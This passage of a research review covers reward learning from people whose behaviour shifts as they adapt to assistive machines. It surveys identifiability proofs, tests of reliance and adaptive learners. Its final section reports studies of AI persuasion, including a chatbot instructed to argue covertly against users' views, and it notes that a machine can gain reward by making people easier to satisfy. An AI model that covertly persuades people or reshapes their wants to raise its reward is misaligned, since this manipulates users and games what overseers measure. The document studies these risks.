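The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. A description of the sensible pair would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice, and people disagree about what counts as a bias.

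Anyone building a learner would exclude the absurd pairs, but this requires assumptions about how people pursue what they want. These assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, cannot come from behaviour alone. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which of the sensible ones is right either. In the cup example, each explanation changes a single number. If anything, the explanation that she cares less is simpler, because it doesn't involve her beliefs about the machine.

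The argument also applies to experiments, because it holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including with the help off. If the reward function can depend on whether the help is on, it can fit any results. An experiment can therefore separate adaptation from changed values only if we assume that switching off the help doesn't change what the person wants. This is plausible when someone wants a cup, but less plausible when someone enjoys writing stories with a chatbot and finds it dull to write them alone.

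Armstrong and Mindermann apply their framework to machines that influence people, for example with manipulative adverts. A customer who buys the product may have wanted it, or the advert may have overridden their preferences, and we can't tell which from the sale alone. They define overriding as putting someone in a situation where their behaviour serves their own reward function badly. This definition seems right, but we can apply it only if we already know the person's reward function.

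Information about how someone reached a decision could help show what they want when their behaviour cannot. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that his hand is even better. Seeing which evidence she used would show which goal she had, but with a human brain someone would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

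### What a correct human model leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even when the human model is correct and the data are unlimited. If a person follows the Boltzmann formula, their behaviour does not reveal whether the reward function gives points for reaching a situation and takes them back, adjusted for discounting, when the person leaves it. It also does not reveal how the reward for an action is divided among its possible outcomes, because only the average affects what the person does.

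That second ambiguity matters for assistance. Suppose a reach for the cup succeeds half the time, and leaving the arm still is worth 3. One reward function gives 10 for a success and 0 for a miss, and another gives the reverse. Both make reaching worth 5 on average, so they predict the same behaviour. If assistance then raises the success rate to 90%, reaching is worth 9 under the first function but only 1 under the second. A machine that had learned the second would conclude that the person now wants it to leave the cup alone.

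A developer would probably notice a reward function that prefers missing, but Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. When the chances of an action's outcomes change, a reward function that perfectly fits the old behaviour can give that action any value. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as on the situation and the action. Assistance is meant to change the chances of success, so a reward function learned from unassisted behaviour may not carry over to assisted behaviour.

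The same change can also help an observer work out what the woman values. If she reached for the cup at both success rates, the observer could rule out the reward function that gives more reward for missing, because it predicts that she would stop. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest learning from several environments. A reward learner would need data from more than one version of the machine, and some idea of what the person believed about each.

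Choices are also ambiguous when people are still learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider someone whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero over time. If this is all the observer knows about how the person learns, the choices can eventually reveal the best option, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is than the others. A robot needs that information to decide how much risk of a spill the cup is worth.

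### When the human model is slightly wrong

Some errors in the human model do little harm. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner using the Boltzmann formula with the wrong $\beta$ will still rank all courses of action correctly, given unlimited data and no other errors. This fits the coffee carrier example, where growing skill exaggerated the inferred preference but did not reverse it. A learner that assumes people always choose optimally has no such tolerance for error.

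None of the standard human models can guarantee a correct result if the learner is wrong about what the person expects each action to lead to, or about how much the person discounts later rewards. The learner makes the first kind of error when someone's internal model of a machine changes and the learner doesn't notice. Skalse and Abate count a result as correct only if the learned reward function would lead to exactly the same behaviour as the true one. They presume that nearly correct assumptions would lead to similar behaviour, but leave that case for later work.

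*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies what happens when the assumed human model is slightly wrong. It first proves a result for continuous actions, such as how hard to push a joystick. For any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs from the assumed model as little as you like, but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour only at the exact actions recorded. In one example, an action becomes a billion times more likely under certain reward functions, but only within a narrow range around the recorded action. Real people are unlikely to behave like this.

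Their second result is more encouraging. It requires that, as the reward for something rises, an action that has started to become less likely doesn't become more likely again. Under a precise version of this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\,[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred settings of the reward function, and $c$ measures how sharply the likelihood of an action varies with those settings. $D_{KL}$ measures how much what the person does, $\pi^*$, differs from what the model predicts, $\tilde\pi$. A better human model therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers made the human model more like these players,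 the error in the inferred reward fell.

The guarantee can be very loose when people plan far ahead. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.9, it allows $D_{KL}$ to be as high as 4 when the error in the assumed beliefs is 0.01. A model that gives a 1% chance to something a person does half the time has a $D_{KL}$ of about 1.6. The actual $D_{KL}$ may be much smaller than the guarantee allows.

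A more serious problem is that $D_{KL}$ compares the person with the model's predictions *for the true reward function*, which the developer doesn't know. In the cup example, a model that keeps $d$ at 1 fits the assisted trials perfectly once the learner has lowered $w$ to 0.6. If she is relying on the help, the true $w$ is 4.2, and the same model would then predict strong steering in 90% of assisted trials instead of 20%, but the developer sees only the perfect fit.

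In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people follow the Boltzmann formula reduced the learner's accuracy far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and walked to a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further away. A learner using the Boltzmann formula would conclude that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the distant one.

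### Turning the help off

The developer can test whether the woman with the joystick cares less about the cup or was relying on the help by switching off the assistance for a few trials. If she cares less, $w$ is 0.6 and she will still steer strongly only 20% of the time. If she was relying on the help, $w$ is still 4.2, $d$ returns to 1, and she will steer strongly 90% of the time. If the developer starts by giving each explanation a 50% probability, one strong trial raises the probability that she was relying on the help to $0.9/(0.9+0.2)$, or 82%, and a second raises it to 95%. A weak first trial would instead lower it to 11%.

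That 11% is too low, because the calculation assumes that $d$ returns to 1 as soon as the help goes off. She may keep steering weakly out of habit. She may also have lost some skill, and no longer expect strong steering to get her the cup. In either case, she could steer strongly in only 20% of unassisted trials while wanting the cup as much as ever. If we add this as a third explanation and start with equal probabilities, one unassisted trial gives:

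| Explanation | Before the trial | After strong steering | After weak steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares less | 33% | 15% | 47% |
| She relied on the help and readjusts at once | 33% | 69% | 6% |
| She relied on the help, but habit or lost skill persists | 33% | 15% | 47% |

If she steers strongly, that is therefore good evidence that she was relying on the help. Weak steering is poor evidence that her values changed, because behaviour can linger after help ends, as the drivers' long glances did after lane-keeping assistance.

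If someone steers weakly after the help is removed, longer practice without it could show whether she has a lingering habit or no longer wants the cup. With a lingering habit, she should gradually steer strongly again, but she has no reason to if she no longer wants the cup. This may take much more than a few trials, as it did with the exoskeletons. Strong steering can also mislead, because a woman who is annoyed at losing the help might push hard whatever she thinks of the cup. If her annoyance lasts, the second trial adds less evidence than the calculation assumes.

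An intervention can't separate two explanations that predict the same response to it. Biechy and colleagues show this in simulations where a program can force a user's chosen option to fail. Some users have confirmation bias, so they tend to overlook failures of an option they already believe in. After a run of forced failures, unbiased users give up on the option, while biased ones keep choosing it. Sixteen rounds were enough to separate the two groups well, or 27 if users remained free to choose. But forced failures don't help identify a user whose only bias is to overlook some successes, because that user notices failures as well as an unbiased user does.

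No people took part in these simulations. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and think developers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that people consent to, and controls to check whether people have changed their beliefs or are just tired, annoyed or distrustful.

### Comparing the tests

Removing assistance is one of several tests a developer could use. Each requires an assumption that the test itself cannot check.

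| Test | Main assumption | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the assistance | What she wants doesn't depend on whether the help is on | She loses the help, which may be unsafe | Habit or lost skill looks like value change |
| Randomise the machine policy | She notices each change and adjusts to it | Many trials, some with worse help | If the changes come too fast, she responds to the average and seems not to care |
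| Replay old inputs on a new machine | The inputs still make sense there | The developer must keep old records and old versions | Replay shows what the inputs achieve, but not why she changed them |
| Compare exposed and unexposed users | The groups were alike beforehand | Large samples, and some people go without help | The machine may have changed values as well as behaviour |
| Offer a choice outside the system | The same values govern both choices | Someone must set up real alternatives | The new setting brings in new reasons |
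| Ask her | She knows why she acts as she does and will say so | Little, apart from the interruption | Her stated reasons can be wrong |

Randomising the machine policy can be gentler than removing the help. If the developer weakens the assistance in some trials, so that $d$ is 0.5, a woman who relies on the help will steer strongly in 52% of those trials, while one who cares less will do so in 20%. When a woman steers strongly in one such trial, the probability that she relies on the help rises from 50% to 72%, compared with 82% when the help is off. The developer therefore needs more trials, but the woman keeps some assistance throughout, which matters if she is driving a car or needs the robot in order to drink. Randomising the order also prevents the developer from mistaking gradual tiredness for a response to the change.

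Replay works best when each input is a complete instruction, as in the experiment that ran people's old prompts on a newer image generator. A joystick record is harder to replay, because the person would have corrected each movement after seeing what the arm did. Replaying the woman's weak steering without assistance could show that the arm misses the cup, so she needed the help to get it. But someone who didn't care about the cup could have steered the same way.

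If the developer decides at random who gets a machine's help, comparing people who got it with people who didn't can show that the machine caused a change. Without random assignment, the groups may have differed from the start, as heavy users of coding agents probably differ from new ones. Even with random assignment, the developer can't tell from this comparison whether the machine changed people's beliefs or their values. A more informative experiment would give half the participants assistance for a month, then let both groups practise without it before testing them. If the groups still differed, immediate reliance on the machine could not be the reason, but lasting habits, lost skill or changed values still could be.

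A choice that needs no steering could narrow this down further. The woman could choose whether the arm should bring her the cup or a biscuit. Effort and her beliefs about steering would no longer affect her choice, so if she chose the cup less often than before she had the help, she probably wants it less compared with the biscuit. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, unlimited comparisons between short sequences of events determine the reward for everything that can happen. Perfectly consistent choices would reveal less, because occasional choices of the worse option show how close the two are in value. But real choices follow the formula only roughly, and they can change with the wording of the question.

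Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. It may be more useful to ask the woman what she expects than why she acts that way. "Would the arm reach the cup if you barely steered?" is a question about $d$. If she answers no, reliance is a less likely explanation. But people can adapt without being able to describe it, as players of the cursor game may have done through trial and error.

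The most convincing evidence of value change would come from combining several tests that have different weaknesses. Suppose the woman still steers weakly after long practice without help, expects strong steering to work, and doesn't choose the cup even when choosing it takes no effort. Habit could explain the first result, and a poor understanding of her own behaviour could explain the second, but neither easily explains the third. The developer could then be fairly confident that she wants the cup less, but not that the assistance caused the change.

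## Reward learners that model the person's adaptation

Tests such as switching off the assistance interrupt people's work, so a developer can run them only occasionally. The rest of the time, a reward learner has to interpret ordinary behaviour. One approach is to estimate the person's values and their internal model of the machine together, and to let both change over time. The estimates are only as good as the learner's assumptions about how each changes.

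### Building the learner

Suppose a warehouse worker pushes a cart with a motor that adds some force of its own. The more the worker values speed, the more total push they want the cart to get. Call that total $v$. If the worker expects the motor to supply $e$, they supply the rest:

$$u = v - e$$

Real efforts vary around $v - e$. If the value of a push falls with the square of its distance from this ideal, the Boltzmann formula gives a bell curve centred on $v - e$, and a higher $\beta$ makes the curve narrower.

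A learner for this cart needs four parts:

- an estimate of the worker's value $v$, which can change slightly from one round to the next;
- an estimate of the expected help $e$, which changes faster and moves towards the help the worker has experienced;
- a record of how much help the motor gave in each round;
- a rule for updating both estimates after each push.

To do the update, the program can keep a long list of weighted guesses, each with a value for $v$ and a value for $e$. After each push, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then moves each guess forward a round by changing $v$ by a small random amount and moving $e$ part of the way towards the recorded help. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a similar procedure to infer someone's goal, but simplifies it by assuming that the person knows the true state of the world, which a learner can't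 assume if it has to allow for mistaken expectations.

Two guesses about $v$ and $e$ can fit the same effort in one round but predict different efforts in the next. Suppose the motor supplies 0.5, the worker closes half the gap between expected and actual help each round, and the latest effort was 0.75. That effort fits both a guess that $v$ is 1 and $e$ is 0.25 and a guess that $v$ is 0.75 and $e$ is still 0. For the next round, the first guess predicts an effort of 0.625 and the second predicts 0.5. If the worker then pushes with 0.625, and efforts typically vary by 0.1, the probability of the first guess rises from 50% to 69%. If the effort in the following round also matches the first guess's prediction, that probability rises to 93%.

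The record has to cover what the worker could notice, because people respond to what they see a machine do. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. Teachers generally couldn't see a robot's updates, so they judged its learning from its behaviour. Some of the robots didn't learn, but their scripted gaze and responses still led people to exaggerate their demonstrations and adjust their timing. A log of those robots' updates would have been empty, so it wouldn't have helped explain why people changed.

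### Four learners watch the same worker

Let $v$ be 1 throughout, and let the motor always supply 0.5. The worker expects no help at first and closes half the gap each round. The last four columns show the value that different learners would infer from the same efforts:

| Round | Expected help | Effort | Static | Correct adaptive | Half weight | Wrong speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
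| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| 4 | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 1 | 0.781 | 0.852 |
| Eventually | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Because the static learner makes the stationarity assumption, it treats effort as a direct measure of value, and its estimate of how much the worker cares about speed falls by half. The correct adaptive learner adds the expected help back to the effort, and its estimate is 1 every time.

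The half-weight learner estimates expected help correctly but adds back only half of it, as though each unit of help replaced only half a unit of effort. Its reward estimate drifts down to 0.75 and stays there. This error is harder to notice than the static learner's because a real change in someone's priorities could also cause a modest fall that levels off, and the developer knows that the learner already allows for adaptation.

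The last learner uses the full weight but assumes the worker closes only a quarter of the gap each round. Its estimate dips to about 0.84 and then recovers. In this example, the error from misjudging how fast someone learns is temporary, unlike the error from misjudging how much the learning matters.

If $v$ is constant, the learner can calculate both the speed and the weight from the efforts alone. Successive falls are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, each half the one before, so the worker closes half the gap each round. If the halving continues, the falls add up to 0.5, the same as the recorded help, so each unit of expected help replaces one unit of effort. But this reasoning assumes that expected help caused the whole fall, and the learner was supposed to find out whether it did.

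### When the difference in speed fails

To see how much the assumed speeds matter, we can remove the record and the rule for how expectations change. The learner then assumes only that $v$ and $e$ each move at random, and that $e$ typically moves three times as far as $v$ in a round. Variance scales with the square of distance, so the variance of $e$ is nine times as large. With exact measurements of effort, Bayes' rule assigns nine tenths of every change in effort to expected help and one tenth to value. When effort falls from 1 to 0.5, the learner estimates the value at 0.95, which is nearly right.

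It would also output 0.95 if the worker had stopped caring about speed and the whole fall had come from $v$. If the developer had assumed equal speeds, it would have output 0.75 in both cases. The split is determined by the developer's assumption, which the efforts do not correct.

Assuming that values change slowly is often reasonable, but people can change their minds overnight, and their expectations can take a long time to settle. Players of the cursor game adapted within seconds, exoskeleton users took nearly two hours of assisted walking, and some drivers were still adapting after weeks. A learner set up for one of these machines would be wrong about the others. A learner also can't use speed to tell tastes from expectations when a machine changes both at the same pace, as a video service might.

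Restoring the record helps separate changes in $v$ from changes in expected help. If the motor has been off for a long time, expected help should be close to zero, so a lasting fall in effort is more likely to come from $v$. If the motor's help changes at known times and effort changes soon afterwards, expectations are the more likely cause. But a worker who never noticed the motor, and whose interest in speed faded along the same curve, would produce the same efforts as in the table. The adaptive learner would also estimate 1 for that worker, which would be wrong.

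### People who know the robot is learning

Published methods solve parts of this problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the person a reason to teach the robot the reward function, and the robot a reason to learn it.

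In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

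The same calculation shows that making one of each is best whenever a paperclip is worth between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone working alone would make one of each only if a paperclip were worth exactly 0.5. A robot that expects the person to teach can infer that the value lies in this range, while one that doesn't will infer that the two items are equally valuable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even if these are not the best way to do the task. They tested the idea on simulated people with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot learned better from demonstrations that visited several rewarding places than from ones that went straight to the best place and stayed there.

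The method infers only the reward, which it treats as fixed. Its optimal solution also assumes that the person and the robot have coordinated perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. The method therefore describes someone who already understands how the robot learns, but not how they came to understand it. In the cart example, it covers only the last row of the table, not the rounds before it.

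### Estimating beliefs before values

Another approach is to measure the person's beliefs first, on tasks where the goal is known. On the cart, a developer could ask the worker to reach a marked speed that needs a total push of 1. If the worker pushes with 0.6, they must expect help of 0.4. If they later choose their own speed and push with 0.5, adding the expected help gives an inferred total push of 0.9.

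*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a general version of this for people who misunderstand how a system moves. The program searches for the beliefs under which a person's actions would have been nearly optimal. It needs several known tasks, because with only one, any action would look optimal for a person who believed that every action leads straight to the goal. It then uses the estimated beliefs to infer what the person wants on new tasks.

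They tested reward inference on simulated users who had mixed up their controls, for example by pressing "left" to go down. The two-stage method inferred the rewards correctly, while ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did not. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The joint update described above may have the same weakness because it also estimates both at once, though it has extra information about what the machine did.

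Twelve people then played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. They flew as though the game ran more slowly than it did, and often crashed. The program estimated where each player expected an action to take the craft, then chose the action that would really take it there. With this help, people crashed less and made successful landings significantly more often. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

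Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that they had estimated people's beliefs accurately. This evidence is only indirect, because the help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might make landing easier whatever the player believed. The experiment didn't test whether the program could infer a real person's unknown reward function.

The method assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same between the known tasks and the new ones. This is reasonable for someone who has practised for a while and still finds the controls awkward. But an estimate made in round two of how much help the cart worker expects would be out of date by round three, so the developer would have to keep repeating the known task or model how the expectation changes.

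Tian and colleagues model this change by collecting records of newcomers learning to operate a robot, then fitting a rule that predicts a person's next internal model from their current one and what they have just seen. The rule can be a neural network, so the developer doesn't have to assume in advance how people learn, for example by Bayes' rule. In one study, a real robot arm that planned with such a rule helped people become better operators.

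This method is the closest of these to the adaptive learner for the cart, with two important differences. The developer chooses whether the changing quantity represents physics, a goal or a set of preferences, so the method doesn't determine whether the person's beliefs or values changed. It also assumes that people plan as though the robot will do nothing, which would fix the help the cart worker expects at zero unless the developer treated the motor as part of the cart's physics.

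### People who are still finding out what they like

People may also change their behaviour because they are learning about their own tastes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps such a person. In each round, the person asks for one of four options, and the robot decides which one they get. Each option has a fixed chance of paying 1 rather than 0, and neither the person nor the robot knows these chances. The person sees the payoff, but the robot sees only the requests.

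The table shows how much a robot's help added to the total reward over 50 rounds, for five simulated people who learned in different ways:

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot knows how they learn | Robot assumes they already know what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
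| Favours options that might turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Help from a robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no help in four of the five cases. One reason is that such a robot can lock in an early mistake. For example, someone might try a new way of arranging their desk, have a bad day and go back to the old way. A robot that always gives people what they have most often asked for will then keep restoring the old arrangement, so the person never gets to try the new one again and perhaps change their mind. In a version where the robot could act alone or let the person choose, the best robot showed the person a range of options and watched what they chose before settling on one.

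A person who learns poorly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. Someone who switches after every failure never settles on the best option, but a robot can infer from each switch that the last attempt failed. When the robot accounted for this, the pair did almost as well as a person following the best possible strategy alone.

A wrong model of how a person learns can be nearly as bad as no model. The person who usually chose the option that had worked best so far benefited only when the robot had exactly the right model of them. All of these people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues say that using simple strategies instead of real human ones is a major limitation.

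### Inferring the goal from improvement

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, use the way behaviour improves as evidence of what someone is trying to achieve. They imagine Bob, who watches Alice learn a board game and works out the rules from how her play changes. Their method assumes that at each stage the learner favours actions that would have done well under their previous policy:

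$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the old policy, $\pi_2$ is the new one, and $\alpha$ measures how much randomness the learner keeps. An observer who knows both policies exactly and how the environment works can recover the reward function from them, apart from adjustments that don't affect which behaviour is best.

In a small grid world, one policy improvement raised a learner's score from −19.7 to 0.72. An observer that saw only the policies before and after this change recovered a reward function that led to the best possible score, 5.68. The harder tests used samples of behaviour from four simulated robots. With three of them, the observer then outperformed the learner it had watched. It failed with the fourth, a one-legged hopping robot, possibly because the robot fell so often early in training that the method inferred a reward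 for lying on the ground.

This method gets the cart example right without estimating expected help. The worker's push and the motor's output total 1.5 at first, then 1.25 and 1.125. An observer who knows the motor's output and assumes the worker is improving can infer that the total is approaching 1.

The method fails if people's behaviour changes for the worse. Suppose the worker comes to trust the motor too much and expects 0.7 when it supplies only 0.5. Effort settles at 0.3 and the total at 0.8, so the observer wrongly infers that the worker wanted 0.8. The behaviour of drivers who look away from the road for longer each week may also be getting worse. Whether it is depends on how much they value safety, which is what the learner is meant to infer.

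Jacq and colleagues tested only artificial learners, and the later methods make assumptions that are hard to satisfy when the learner is a person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes that the observer knows the learner's internal policy settings at each stage, which nobody can observe in a person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the learner's actions, but assumes that the learner takes small gradient steps of a known size.

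Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume less about how people learn. If someone follows the Boltzmann formula and their estimates of what things are worth approach the truth fast enough, an observer can count how often they choose each option and convert the shares into rewards. The early mistakes matter less as the record grows. If the person's total error after $T$ rounds is about $\sqrt{T}$, their average error is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. The observer's error also shrinks, but more slowly when the person rarely chooses some options. This is a theoretical result about a fixed environment. If a developer updates the machine every few weeks, people may have to start learning again before the early mistakes have averaged out.

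### Language-model assistants

A user of a language-model assistant can have almost any beliefs and goals, so a program can't list every possibility and calculate its probability. *MindZero* (2026) instead trains a model that handles text and images to propose likely explanations of the user's behaviour and estimate their probabilities. These explanations can include both the user's beliefs and their goals, and the assistant can use them to offer help before the user asks.

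This could replace the list of guesses in the cart example, but the explanations would have to include what the user expects from the assistant. Someone who types a three-word request may want something simple or expect the assistant to fill in the details. A model that infers only the user's beliefs about the task would miss this difference.

In conversation, an assistant can also gather evidence by asking questions. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a way to infer goals from open-ended conversation. It also cites research showing that people construct preferences as they are asked about them. This undermines the assumption that values change slowly, since a user may form a preference in the same few minutes that they learn what the assistant can do. The paper adds that language-model agents tend to make assumptions early in long conversations,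 with unsatisfactory results. An early mistake about a user's expectations could therefore affect the rest of the conversation.

### Finding the best outcome without a reward function

Some developers may not need to know a person's reward function. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa and colleagues find the person's best outcome without knowing that function.

As in the earlier cursor games, the person controls $h$, the machine controls $m$, and the display shows the person's cost. In the simplest version the cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$, which is lowest when both actions are zero. The machine isn't given this information, so it starts with a guess about the best pair of actions and runs two trials. In one it holds $m$ at the guessed value, and in the other it follows the person's movements.

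Suppose the machine guesses $h = 0$ and $m = 0.4$. In the first trial it stays at 0.4, and the person's best choice is $h = 0$. In the second it plays $m = h + 0.4$, so the person can now move the machine. Their cost is lowest at $h = -0.2$, which brings the machine to 0.2. The machine takes 0.2 as its new guess and repeats the process. Its next guesses are 0.1 and 0.05, as the person pulls it closer to what they want with each pair of trials.

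Isa and colleagues tested this with 140 people online, 80 of them in the simplest version and 60 in versions where one or both sides controlled two numbers. The machine's guesses moved quickly to the true minimum in every version. Pilot experiments with the costs from the earlier cursor games also worked.

The algorithm needs no $\beta$, no estimate of expected help and no assumption about how people learn from round to round, so it avoids the errors in the cart table. But it assumes that people find their best response to each new machine policy before the trial ends. The simplest version gave them about five seconds to adapt before the machine began averaging their actions. Isa and colleagues suggest using the method for exoskeletons, where trials this short would measure people who had barely begun to learn.

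The algorithm also can't show how much worse the other outcomes are. If the second term of the cost were $5m^2$ instead of $\tfrac{1}{2}m^2$, the algorithm would end at the same point. But if a fault then left the machine stuck at 0.4, the person would lose 0.8 instead of 0.08, and nothing the algorithm had learned would show whether a repair was urgent. If the best point moves, the algorithm can follow it but can't show whether the person's values or their expectations changed.

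*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimates a reward function for each person from the outcomes they say they prefer, and separately learns which outcomes each machine policy produces. Because the reward concerns what happens to the person, not the device's settings, it could remain useful after the device changes. But the system would have to relearn which outcomes each policy produces, and these may also shift while people are still getting used to the device.

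### What each method needs

| Method | What it infers | Main assumptions | Data | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Reward function | Fixed values; the person understands how the robot learns | Actions in a shared task | None |
| Reddy and colleagues | Beliefs, then the goal or reward | Beliefs stay the same | Actions on several tasks with known goals | 12 people |
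| Tian and colleagues | How an internal model changes | The person plans as if the robot will do nothing | Records of newcomers learning | A robot-arm study |
| Chan and colleagues | The person's best option | Fixed values; a known way of learning | Repeated requests | None |
| Jacq and colleagues | Reward function | Fixed values; behaviour keeps improving | Behaviour at several stages of learning | None |
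| Isa and colleagues | The best outcome only | Fixed values; people adapt within each trial | Trials with varied machine policies | 140 people |

The method tested with the most people infers the least, and its participants were assigned a cost to minimize. Everyone in the spacecraft game also knew what they were supposed to do. None of the three studies with people required a program to separate an unknown reward function from the person's changing expectations of the machine, as the cart's learner must. The evidence that a program can separate the two comes from proofs and simulations, and the simulated person usually learns in a way the program's designers chose.

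For a device that does the same job every day, such as an exoskeleton on a treadmill, finding the best outcome directly seems safer, if each trial lasts long enough for the person to adapt. A household robot or a general assistant has to act in new situations, so it needs some estimate of what the person values. Its developer could start with the two-stage method, measuring the person's expectations on tasks with known goals and repeating this after each update to the machine.

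## What a learner should do when values do change

If a reward learner correctly accounts for adaptation and still detects a change in a person's values, its developer must decide whether the machine should serve the old values or the new ones. The decision is harder if the machine helped cause the change, because a machine rewarded for satisfying people can sometimes get more reward by making them easier to satisfy.

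### How far AI moves opinions and wants

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran the largest field experiment on this, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they instructed one group's chatbot to spend eight weeks covertly arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else kept the unmodified chatbot during that time. Some of this second group then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

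Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If we treat people's answers as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

Most people rarely saw the covert argument. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings saw the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, and their views shifted no further. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for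 the open argument.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because people answered the questions straight after it. In a separate test, a chatbot that praised social media shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Some of the 21 points would probably fade too.

It is not clear that anyone's values changed. The researchers averaged three items: whether the government should provide a basic income, whether people supported $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should have a guaranteed income large enough to live on. The last item comes closest to measuring a value. After hearing that such payments cost less than they thought, someone could change their answers to the other two and still care about the same things as before. Others may have reported a shift because they had just lost an argument.

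Other persuasion studies leave the same doubt. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, though people can become less sure of a view without wanting something different. Attempts to strengthen their views had no detectable effect.

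The best evidence about what people want comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Kirk and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it act warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

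At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, users of the warm versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than users of the cold ones did. They also agreed more strongly that they felt sad when the week's conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting and liking, as happens in a milder form of dependence. A month with the warm versions brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health compared with a month with the cold ones.

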